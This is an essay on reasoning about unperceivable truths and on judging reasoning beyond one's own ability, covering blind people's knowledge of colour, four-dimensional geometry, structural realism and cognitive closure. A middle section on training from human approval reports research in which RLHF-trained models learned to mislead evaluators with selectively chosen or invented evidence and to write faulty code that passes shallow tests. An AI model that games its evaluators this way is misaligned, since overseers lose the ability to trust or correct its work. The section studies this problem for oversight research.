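# Reasoning About What Humans Cannot Perceive, and Judging Reasoning Beyond Human Ability

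## Perceiving, understanding, producing and checking

People can reason correctly about things they have never perceived, and they sometimes have to judge reasoning that is better than their own. Philosophers and mathematicians have thought about both abilities for centuries. The limits of these abilities now also matter in practice, because AI systems outdo people at some kinds of intellectual work and somebody has to decide whether the systems' answers are right.

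Someone blind from birth can correctly say that blue and yellow paint mix to make green. Many blind people also know how colours relate to one another, including that they form a circle and that red is closer to orange than to green, according to the review article *Consensus Paper* (2023). A blind person can also learn why the mixture is green. Blue paint absorbs most long-wavelength light and yellow paint absorbs most short-wavelength light, so the mixture reflects mainly the wavelengths in between, which sighted people call green. But none of this lets the blind person see green, and if she picks up the wrong tube of paint, she will not notice until somebody tells her.

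In most senses of "know", she knows that blue and yellow make green. But the word is too coarse here, because it covers several things that a person can have or lack separately.

### Five relations to a truth

Take some true claim and a person. The person may stand in any of these relations to it:

- To *perceive* a truth is to be aware, through the senses, of the state of affairs that makes it true.
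- To *state* it is to express it in words or symbols, and to use them as other competent speakers do.
- To *derive* it is to reach it by reasoning from other things one accepts.
- To *check* it is to establish that it is correct once someone has put forward the answer or the argument, whether or not one could have produced that answer or argument oneself.
- To *grasp* it is to understand what the claim says and why it is true, beyond being able to state it or derive it.

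*Producing* means finding an answer or an argument. The usual way is to derive it, but a lucky guess or a long search can also produce a right answer.

Macaque monkeys perceive colours but cannot talk about them. Their visual system encodes colour the same way the human one does, yet in *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that the monkeys they tested did not sort colours into shared categories as people do. One monkey had a private category. The researchers concluded that shared categories depend on something besides vision, such as language.

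A person can also state a truth without being able to derive it. Anyone can learn that marigolds are yellow by being told, but nothing else most people know about marigolds leads to that conclusion. Experiments by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group suggest that blind people learn more about colour than arbitrary facts like this one. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), she uses the marigold example to describe the old intuition, dating back to John Locke, that such facts are all they can learn.

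Esref Armagan, a Turkish artist blind from birth, learned to paint by deriving colours he could not check. As a child he asked what colour everything was, and in time he could make educated guesses. He reasoned, according to TRT World's *Esref Armagan*, that leaves are green unless it is autumn, and that a flower's scent reveals which flower it is and therefore its colour. When he first painted the shadow of an apple, he made it red, and his father told him that he had painted two apples. Armagan had assumed that a shadow has the colour of the object that casts it, but it is a darker shade of the surface it falls on. He could not tell on his own that his guess about the leaves was good and his guess about the shadow was bad. He needed someone who could see, and Simon Hayhoe, in *How can you paint in colour if you are blind?*, quotes him as saying that he learned "By asking and showing – over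 and over again."

A person who lacks a method, rather than sight, can also produce an argument that they cannot check. The French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy, in MacTutor's *The Mechanism of Mental Operations among Mathematicians*, tells of a distinguished doctor who sent him a long proof of Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians already knew that no such proof can exist, and the doctor admitted that he had almost certainly made a mistake, but neither he nor the friends he consulted could find it. Denjoy found it easily with a method of Henri Poincaré's, which gives the geometrical words new meanings and asks which steps of the argument still hold. The method works because there are meanings of "line" and "plane" under which Euclid's other axioms are true and the parallel postulate is false. Under those meanings, some step of any supposed proof must fail, and that step is the error.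 Denjoy could therefore test any argument of this kind, including ones that he would never have thought of.

People can often check a mathematical proof without grasping why the result is true. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²: 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this, we first note that the claim holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for some number *k*, then the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)², so the claim also holds for *k* + 1, and therefore for every whole number from 1 upwards. A reader can confirm each line without seeing what odd numbers have to do with squares. A drawing of *k*² dots in a square shows the connection. We get the next larger square by adding a row of *k* dots along one side, a column of *k* dots along an adjacent side, and one dot in the corner. This border has 2*k* + 1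 dots, so adding the next odd number always completes the next square. The algebra is the same as before, but most people who see the drawing feel that they now know why the claim is true.

Anna Sierpinska, who studies how people learn mathematics, takes up Poincaré's question of whether understanding a proof consists in checking each step in turn and finding it correct. Poincaré thought that it does for a few people, but that most also want to know why the steps follow in that order and not some other.

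The five relations are not ordered so that each requires the one before it. The blind person who follows the explanation of why paints mix to green seems to grasp something she cannot perceive, and the reader of the short proof has checked something he does not yet grasp.

### Two questions

Can people reason soundly about what they cannot perceive or grasp? And can they judge reasoning that they could not have produced?

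Reasoning about what one cannot perceive is hard because of its subject matter, and a person can face this difficulty without having anyone else's argument to assess. The philosophers Bryan Magee and Martin Milligan, who had been blind since early childhood, debated the problem in letters that Ian Hacking reviewed in *On Blindness* (London Review of Books, 1997). Magee held that many descriptions have a visual content that only direct experience can supply, and that a blind person who learns to use the words acquires a meaning "of no more than a behaviourist, black-box type". Milligan asked him to say what the missing content was. He argued that if nobody can put it into words, it cannot affect whether an inference is valid, and so is not part of the concept. He agreed that he lacked the images, and some of the emotions, that words call up in sighted people.

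Milligan's reply is a good defence of the view that a blind person can reason soundly about colour. If validity depends only on what words can express, a blind person's inferences about colour can be as sound as anyone's. The reply is a weaker defence of the view that a blind person can understand claims about colour, since Magee could answer that understanding a claim takes more than drawing the right inferences from it. It also doesn't help with checking whether a claim is true. Armagan could put his idea about shadows into words, but it was wrong, and he could not have found that out by thinking harder about the words.

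Judging someone else's reasoning can be hard even when the subject is entirely familiar. A spectator at a chess match who sees the whole board and knows the rules can tell who won, even if the players are far more skilled than he is. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the AI researcher Jan Leike, uses chess as an example because people can see that a strategy succeeded without understanding it. Judging another reasoner also carries risks that reasoning alone does not, because the other reasoner chooses what to show and may want the judge to agree whether or not the conclusion is true.

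The two difficulties occur together when the judge cannot grasp the subject that the other reasoner is reasoning about. Blind people deal with a mild version of this every day. As a small child, Armagan noticed that people warned him about passing cars and puddles but never warned one another, and when he asked his parents about it at the age of four, he learned that other people could see. Magee asked Milligan how he was made aware that others had a sense he lacked, and Milligan answered that some people can drive a bus for hours through traffic without hitting anything. Both men had good evidence, from what sighted people could do, that sighted people had a source of knowledge closed to them. That evidence showed that sighted people are reliable in general, but neither man could use it to check a particular report, for example that the apple's shadow was grey.

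A blind person knows what a puddle is and can detect one by stepping in it. But some philosophers think human minds cannot form the concepts needed to understand certain truths, a condition they call cognitive closure. Someone judging an argument about such a truth would not understand its conclusion, and so would not know what to count as evidence against it.

### Training on human approval

Judging a stronger reasoner has become a practical problem with AI because developers train language models partly on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts to compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour in video games and simulated robotics, and trained the program towards whatever people preferred. With a language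 model, people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The truth of an answer affects training only through the raters' opinion of it. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score that kind highly and the language model learns to produce more of it.

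Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people evaluate the output of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. For each question, evaluators saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own test cases.

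For the passages, one version of the training used a reward model built from ordinary user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of two models. After that training, evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, also with hardly any gain in correctness, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to try.

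In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They had seen in a pilot study that people rely on a few simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as human evaluators agreed with each other, but it built in a known human weakness. The result with Chatbot Arena preferences is stronger evidence because nobody designed that reward to be easy to exploit. Both models were small even in 2024, and the evaluators were short of time, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism requires only judges who make systematic mistakes and a model that training can push towards exploiting those mistakes.

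### Scalable oversight

Researchers named the general problem before anyone trained chatbots in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is something like whether the user would be happy with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. The paper uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when it is impractical to evaluate the true objective often. In this example, the user is able to judge the office and lacks only the time to do it often.

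Later work is about an overseer who might fail even with unlimited time. An overseer is the person or system responsible for judging an AI system's work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or criticism, that keeps working after AI systems reach and pass human level. Most researchers now use the term in this sense, to mean the methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their overseers at the task being judged. The capability gap is how much more able the system is than its overseer at that task.

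Leike expects the gap to widen because AI systems will be able to do harder tasks as the technology improves, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate will stay the same. He expects RLHF to begin to fail when AI systems can do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate. When Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022, no system broadly exceeded human abilities, so they had to study the problem with models that experts could still correct. Systems have become much more capable since then. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

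Bowman and colleagues thought that any solution would very likely involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models. One proposal they list is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. A debater on the wrong side has an incentive to mislead the judge. Bowman and colleagues see this as an advantage for research, because it tests an oversight method against a capable opponent while experts can still say which side was right.

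## What can be known about things nobody can perceive

Aristotle claimed that people cannot think without mental images, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a similar intuition as very common among sighted people. If Aristotle was right, a person blind from birth cannot really think about colour, and nobody can think about four-dimensional space. Psychologists have tested how well people do both.

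### What blind people know about appearances

If blind people learn how things look by remembering what sighted people tell them, as Locke supposed, they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny tested this prediction in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) with 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, 20 in person and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then compared the groups' patterns on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

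The blind and sighted groups agreed closely on shape (0.81) and texture (0.77) but much less on colour (0.35). Sighted participants consistently put white animals in one pile and pink ones in another, while blind participants' piles showed no such groups and differed from one person to the next. Yet colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to describe. They mostly used the same one or two words to label each colour pile, while their labels for the shape piles were long and varied. So blind people knew least about the feature that was easiest to describe, which is the opposite of what Locke's view predicts.

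Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out a good deal about how an ostrich looks without a description. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same kind of inference led 55% of blind participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, as other fish do. Shark scales are too fine to see easily, and 75% of sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

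This way of reasoning fails for colour because an animal's colour has little to do with its kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Another possible explanation for the result is that people talk less about the colours of animals, although Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do. The experiment also does not rule out Locke's view that a blind person can use a description of a shape because she knows other shapes by touch, but has nothing comparable for colour.

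Blind people are better at inferring colour when it has a purpose that they can work out. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. Having many colours helps half of these objects, such as a fairy tale book, do their job. For the other half, such as an instruction manual, it is irrelevant or distracting. The guesses of blind participants correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. One sighted participant explained a guess about the fairy tale book by saying, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

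Nobody seems to have repeated the animal experiment exactly, but Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, reached a similar result with a different method and in a different language. They asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to list the features of animals and objects, and to act them out in silence. The two groups' lists had much in common but differed in the details, especially for animals. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to produce a gesture for an animal or for something too large to handle, such as a bridge. The researchers found no such difference for things that people pick up and use, such as spoons.

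People who give the same answers may store what they know differently. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compares brain activity in blind and sighted people as they use their knowledge of objects' colours. Some brain regions support this knowledge only in the sighted, but a region in the left temporal lobe supports it in both groups. The researchers concluded that this knowledge takes at least two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning. Sighted people have both, which suggests that what a blind person knows about roses is not a makeshift replacement for what sighted people know. The two forms may be hard to separate. According to *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, the visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to represent knowledge about objects.

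### Judging four-dimensional shapes

Blind people can learn a lot from people who see, but nobody can learn about four-dimensional space this way, because nobody has ever seen it. Such a space would have a fourth direction at right angles to length, width and height. Mathematicians describe a point in it with four numbers instead of three, and a computer can calculate and display the three-dimensional slices of a four-dimensional object. Similarly, the slices of a three-dimensional object are two-dimensional. If a ball passes through a sheet of paper, its slice in the plane of the paper starts as a dot, grows into a disc, then shrinks and disappears.

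*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews several experiments with displays of this sort. In one from 2009, four adults viewed four-dimensional tetrahedra in virtual reality, slice by slice, as if they were walking along the fourth direction. They then judged an angle or the distance between two corners, without feedback. The true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the condition. The experimenters concluded that the participants relied on visual imagery rather than algebra, though the imagery was primitive and short-lived.

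This task may not require anyone to represent four-dimensional space, because a length is one-dimensional and an angle is two-dimensional even in four-dimensional space. The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang pointed this out and asked three adults to judge a figure's hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their estimates also correlated with the true values, but other researchers have questioned whether even judging hypervolume requires a four-dimensional representation.

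Experiments on navigation have the same weakness. In Aflalo and Graziano's *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, people who practised in a virtual maze with four spatial dimensions learned to travel to the end of a winding corridor and point back accurately to where they had started. According to Ogmen and colleagues, five adults trained for up to an hour a day over several weeks and did better than two computer models that used only three-dimensional reasoning. But a person can also solve the task by keeping a separate running total for each of the four directions, with no overall sense of the space. In similar mazes at UC Irvine, all the observers improved, but only two showed that they could account for every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

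*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied shape instead. Six students, including one of the researchers, watched pairs of moving wireframe cubes in a virtual-reality headset and said which cube was keeping its shape. This is hard to tell for a four-dimensional cube, because its three-dimensional projection changes shape even when the cube itself does not. One student did little better than guessing in the first round. In the second round, the other five could move their heads to see the cubes from different angles, and they answered correctly about 97% of the time for ordinary cubes and about 90% of the time for four-dimensional ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with five people can easily miss a real difference. The researchers call the ability "3 1/2 D perception", because the participants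 used four-dimensional information but gave no evidence of experiencing a four-dimensional shape.

These experiments were all small, and none settles whether anyone can picture four dimensions. But people can reason about four dimensions, or ten, without picturing them.

### A ball that does not fit in its box

A square with sides of length 4 holds four discs of radius 1, one in each corner. Each disc touches two sides of the square and its two neighbours. A small fifth disc fits in the middle, touching the other four. The same works in three dimensions with a cube of side 4, eight balls of radius 1, and a ninth ball in the middle. How large is the middle ball in *d* dimensions?

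Put the centre of the cube at the point whose coordinates are all 0, so that the cube extends from −2 to 2 in every direction. The centres of the surrounding balls are the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. There are two choices for each of the *d* coordinates, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^*d* surrounding balls. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the centre of the cube to the centre of any of these balls is

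√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √*d*.

The surrounding ball's radius is 1 of that distance. The rest is the middle ball's radius, which is therefore √*d* − 1.

| Dimensions | Surrounding balls | Radius of the middle ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 |

In four dimensions, the middle ball is as large as the others. In nine, its radius is 2, which is also the distance from the centre of the cube to each face, so the ball touches every face. In ten dimensions it sticks out of the cube, although the 1,024 balls around it are still inside. From 1,206 dimensions up, the middle ball has a larger volume than the cube.

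Coordinates also show how the middle ball gets past the surrounding ones. Most people first think this must be a mistake, because in two or three dimensions the surrounding balls clearly hem it in. The centre of one face of the cube is (2, 0, 0, …, 0), and the nearest surrounding balls have their centres at points with first coordinate 1 and all other coordinates 1 or −1. Each of these centres differs from the centre of the face by exactly 1 in every coordinate, so the distance between them is √*d*, the same as the distance from each of these centres to the middle of the cube. As the number of dimensions rises, the surrounding balls stay the same size but the gaps at the faces get wider, and eventually the middle ball bulges out through them.

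Anyone who follows the two calculations can derive and check the result, and arguably understands it too, since the calculation about the faces shows why it is true. But nobody can picture it, and picturing ordinary balls in an ordinary box leads people to the wrong answer. The algebra is more reliable here because it doesn't depend on a picture. Pythagoras's rule involves adding squares, and adding ten squares is no harder in principle than adding three.

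### Bats, and Mary's first sight of red

It is hard to say what someone who could picture the ten-dimensional ball would know about it that other people do not. Many philosophers do think, however, that someone who can see colours, or who had another animal's senses, would know something that people without those senses do not.

Most bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. A scientist can learn how the sound travels, how the bat's brain processes it, and which sizes and shapes the bat can tell apart. Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that none of this tells the scientist what the experience is like for the bat. He argued that imagining having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic does not help either, because it only shows what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel did think people could make some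 progress. He suggested developing new concepts to explain experiences to those who cannot have them, so that a person blind from birth could learn something of what it is like to see. He expected these concepts to work best for the structural features of perception, and to leave something out.

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson argued that the physical facts are not all the facts there are. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything she knows about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows all the physical facts about colour, light and the brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. Since she already knew every physical fact, he argued, what she learns must be a fact that is not physical.

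Knut Nordby, a real scientist in a similar position, studied vision but was born unable to see any colours. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours are really like.

David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something, but he argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that she gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now recognise red when she sees it, remember it, and imagine it when it is not there. No book could have given her these abilities, just as no book can make someone able to swim. Lewis thought the trouble lay with learning from lessons at all, not with physics in particular. If there were non-physical facts about souls or spirits, Mary could have studied those in her room as well and still not have known what it is like to see red.

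The philosopher Earl Conee objected that people can know what an experience is like without having Lewis's abilities. Suppose that Mary cannot form mental images. When she looks at a ripe tomato, she surely knows what it is like to see red, even though she cannot imagine red a moment later. Someone could also, it seems, be able to imagine a shade but never have done so, and so not yet know what the shade is like. These objections seem to show that knowing what red is like is not the same as being able to imagine or remember it. They do not show that it consists in knowing a further fact, and Conee did not think it does. He thought Mary becomes acquainted with red, much as someone who has read about a city can become acquainted with it by visiting it. Jackson later gave up his argument.

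All of these philosophers can accept that Mary made no mistakes in her room. But like the blind person with the wrong tube of paint, she could not have picked out red by sight, and would have needed to ask somebody or use an instrument that measures wavelengths. So even if Lewis is right that she was missing no facts, she lacked a way of checking that sighted people use all the time.

### Newman's objection to Russell

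Bertrand Russell used a similar case more than fifty years before Jackson. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he wrote that a blind man could know the whole of physics, so whatever sighted people know and the blind man does not is no part of physics. Russell thought that everyone is in much the same position in relation to the physical world, because people are directly aware only of their own perceptions and have to infer what causes them. Different perceptions presumably have different causes, so the pattern of relations among a person's perceptions should match a pattern among the causes. Russell held that this pattern is all anyone can know about physical things beyond perception. It gives people a structural description of the physical world, which covers how things are related to one another but not what the things or relations are.

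Many philosophers still hold views of this kind, now called structural realism. Structural realism is a form of scientific realism, the view that we ought to believe in the unobservable things our most successful theories describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that many supporters and opponents of scientific realism consider this its most defensible form.

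In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman showed that Russell's view leaves people with almost no knowledge of the unperceived world, because any collection with the right number of things has a given structure under some relation.

An example with three objects shows how this works. Ann is Beth's mother, and Beth is Cleo's mother. To get a purely structural description of this family, we leave out who the three are and also what the relation is. We are left with this:

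*There are exactly three things, and there is some relation that holds from one of them to a second, from the second to the third, and in no other case.*

We can call three spoons in a drawer *p*, *q* and *r*. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, which holds from the first member of each pair to the second. The set containing (*p*, *q*) and (*q*, *r*) is therefore a relation that holds from *p* to *q*, from *q* to *r*, and in no other case, so the description is true of the spoons. This argument uses nothing about spoons, so the description is also true of any other three things.

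Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs like (*p*, *p*). Each pair can be in the relation or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. Exactly six of them have the structure of the family, one for each order in which we can arrange the three things. These six relations exist whatever the three things are, so we learn from the description only that there are exactly three things.

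The general proof works the same way. Given any structure, and any collection with as many things as the structure has places, we can assign each thing to a different place and let the relation hold between two things exactly when the structure links their places. This relation has the required structure. The argument also works for infinite collections of the right size.

If all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation in it has a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains, or that it contains enough things to form that structure. Russell wrote to Newman that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that the claim was either false or trivial, and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself.

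Newman's result doesn't undermine the example of the ball in the box. A mathematical theorem applies to every system that has a certain structure, whatever the system is made of. The theorem about the middle ball is true of any collection of points that obeys the rule for distances, so nobody has to specify which collection they mean. Russell, however, wanted to know about one particular world, and knowing that *some* relation has the right structure is not enough for that.

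### Tying a description to the world

Frigg and Votsis (2011) consider Newman's objection the most notable one to the view that we can know only structure. Defenders of this view have tried to answer it by adding to the purely structural description, and these additions show how much knowledge beyond structure people need.

One reply is that the relation among the spoons is just an arbitrary list of pairs, whereas being someone's mother is a real connection in the world. Philosophers call relations natural if they mark real divisions in the world. If we restrict the description to natural relations, it becomes the claim that some *natural* relation has the structure of the family, which may well be false of the spoons. Newman had already considered requiring the relation to be real rather than fictitious, or important rather than trivial, but he found it absurd to treat importance as a basic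 feature of the world.

The reply also requires more than structure, because to use it we have to understand what it means for a relation to be natural. If we say only that naturalness is some property that certain relations have and others lack, Newman's argument applies to naturalness too, since we can pick any property that the arbitrary list of spoons happens to have and treat it as naturalness. If we do understand what naturalness is, we know something about the world's relations besides their structure. We would also need some reason to think that the pattern we have inferred belongs to a natural relation, and the pattern itself does not provide one.

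Melia and Saatsi, whose proposals Yudell discusses in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, reject this restriction. They prefer to add phrases like "it is physically necessary that" to the description. This excludes some arbitrary lists, because no natural law connects a spoon's place in our list with anything else about the spoon, whereas natural law does require a mother to be older than her daughter. But we then have to understand what physical necessity is, which again goes beyond knowing a structure.

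Another reply is to keep some words tied to observation. Imagine a sealed box with three lamps on the outside that light up one after another when someone presses a button. According to one theory, the box has three hidden parts, each part drives the next, and each part switches on one lamp. Everyone can see the lamps, so we keep the words for them and replace only "drives" and "switches on" with "some relation". The result is what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey: there are three hidden things that stand in some relation to one another, each of them stands in some relation to one lamp, and the lamps light up in the corresponding order.

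This sentence is not trivial, because it would be false if the lamps lit up in a different order. On Newman's view, we learn from a Ramsey sentence that the theory fits what we can observe, but beyond that we learn only the number of hidden things. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns that people often miss the first part and take Newman to mean that we learn only how many things there are. Three loose marbles would make our sentence about the lamps true, because we can assign each marble to a lamp and list the pairs, as we did with the spoons.

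Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough* that structural claims may be informative even if they are trivial in Newman's sense, and that they may be the most we can hope for. He is right that they can be informative, because we can use the Ramsey sentence to predict what the lamps will do. But a person who wants to know what is inside the box learns very little from that sentence if three marbles would satisfy it just as well as a working machine.

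In *Structural realism* (2008), the philosopher Peter Ainsworth distinguished three forms of structural realism and found the main positive argument for the weakest of them unconvincing. The next year, in the review article *Newman's Objection*, he considered eight replies to Newman, including attempts to give some relations a privileged status and to save the Ramsey sentence, and concluded that none was adequate.

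This is a problem for the doctrine that people know *only* the structure of the unperceived world, but it does not show that they can know nothing more about it. Suppose that, according to the theory of the box, each hidden part *touches* the next, and that "touches" has its ordinary meaning. The theory is then false if the box contains three marbles lying apart. We learned the word from things we can see and feel, but we also understand it when somebody uses it about things we cannot. One relation that holds among perceived things and can also hold among unperceived ones is enough to stop the trick with the lists. Russell said much the same in his letter to Newman. He wrote that he had always assumed the physical world to be continuous in space and time with the world of perceptions, so that he knew at least one relation between them as more than a bare pattern.

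Knowledge of things nobody perceives therefore needs some tie to things somebody does perceive. Blind people's knowledge of colour has several such ties. If a blind woman knew only which colours are similar to which, she could not tell which one was red. On a circle of evenly spaced colours, for example, we could move every name a third of the way round without changing any of the similarities. But she also knows that ripe strawberries are red, and she can pick up a strawberry. She knows that colours depend on wavelengths of light, and she learned the word "red" from people who use it for things they see. These facts settle which colour she means, even though she has never seen it.

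Some ties to human experience are weaker than others. It is less clear what it means for two atoms to touch than for two marbles, because atoms have no sharp surfaces. Physicists can still describe the distance and forces between atoms and test those descriptions with instruments whose readings they can see. If the world has properties that no chain of such relations connects to human experience, human minds may be cognitively closed to them.

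## Whether some truths are closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave cognitive closure its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot allow it to grasp the property or understand the theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. Being closed to some minds does not make a property less real. Electrons exist even though, presumably, no monkey can form the concept of one.

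Closure is different from ordinary ignorance. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) gives the example of how many cells a particular dinosaur had. Nobody will ever know, because the evidence is lacking, but everyone has the concepts to understand what it would mean for the dinosaur to have had ten trillion.

McGinn thought a mind could be troubled by a question even if it was closed to the answer. He imagined a mind that can only form ideas copied from what it perceives, as David Hume believed human minds do. It might watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not think about atoms. McGinn believed people are in this position with consciousness. He thought some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces conscious experience, but people cannot form a concept of that property. Looking inward doesn't help,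 because they find their experiences but not the connection with the brain. Studying the brain doesn't help either, because they find things arranged in space, and McGinn thought no spatial property could explain experience.

Erhan Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that human minds may be closed to some properties, but thinks that McGinn's reasons for including the property that explains consciousness undermine McGinn's own view. McGinn insists that this property is natural, but he also places it outside space. Descartes's theory of the soul counts as non-natural because it, too, explains the mind by something outside space. This is a serious problem for McGinn's account of consciousness, but other truths could still be closed to human minds.

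Other philosophers have argued for closure without naming an example. According to *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), Jerry Fodor called a mind *epistemically bounded* if its organisation significantly limits the beliefs it can have. Vlerick takes this to mean that there are true and non-trivial beliefs it cannot have. Fodor found it hard to see how any plausible theory of the mind could avoid this result. Bricks, which have no mental structure, learn nothing. A mind that can learn must start with some structure, and that structure presumably makes some thoughts possible and others impossible.

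Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. Before the discovery of the structure of DNA, how living things inherit their features was a problem rather than a mystery. Chomsky thinks people have an inborn capacity for science, much as he thinks children have an inborn capacity for language that lets them learn some possible languages and not others. He expects some true theories to lie outside this capacity, but does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

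In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel compared humanity with people who never develop past the mental age of nine. They can talk to other adults and learn a great deal, but they will never understand the theory of relativity. If everyone were like this, and one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right, though nobody could confirm it. Nagel thought that our situation may be similar, whether or not cleverer beings exist.

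### The argument from other animals

A common argument for closure goes like this:

1. Every other animal has a mind that is closed to some truths.
2. The human mind is an animal mind, and evolution produced it as it produced the rest.
3. So some truths are probably closed to the human mind.

Without the word "other", the argument would assume what it sets out to prove. The word makes it an argument from analogy, which depends on how similar people are to other animals in the relevant way. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares it to Thomas Reid's argument that there might be life on other planets because they resemble the Earth, for instance in getting light from the sun. An argument like Reid's gives us a reason to take an idea seriously, but not much more.

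David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tries to derive a probability from the comparison with other species, using a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the rule puts the probability that it will happen next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Wolpert counts billions of species, none of which can understand the whole of physical reality. If *n* is one billion, the rule puts the chance that humans are an exception at about one in a billion.

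Wolpert admits that this argument is crude. It would also show that people almost certainly cannot do algebra, because none of those species can. Laplace's rule is only reasonable for cases that we have no reason to treat differently, and the dispute is about whether people are different.

A better reason to think that evolution left gaps in human understanding is that brains use a lot of energy. Wolpert argues that natural selection would not have favored abilities that did nothing for our ancestors' survival, and McGinn makes the same point in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*. But people discovered quantum physics, which did nothing for our ancestors' survival either. McGinn explains such knowledge as a by-product of useful abilities. That is plausible, but nobody knows how far the by-products extend, so the argument from energy use doesn't settle whether anything is beyond human understanding.

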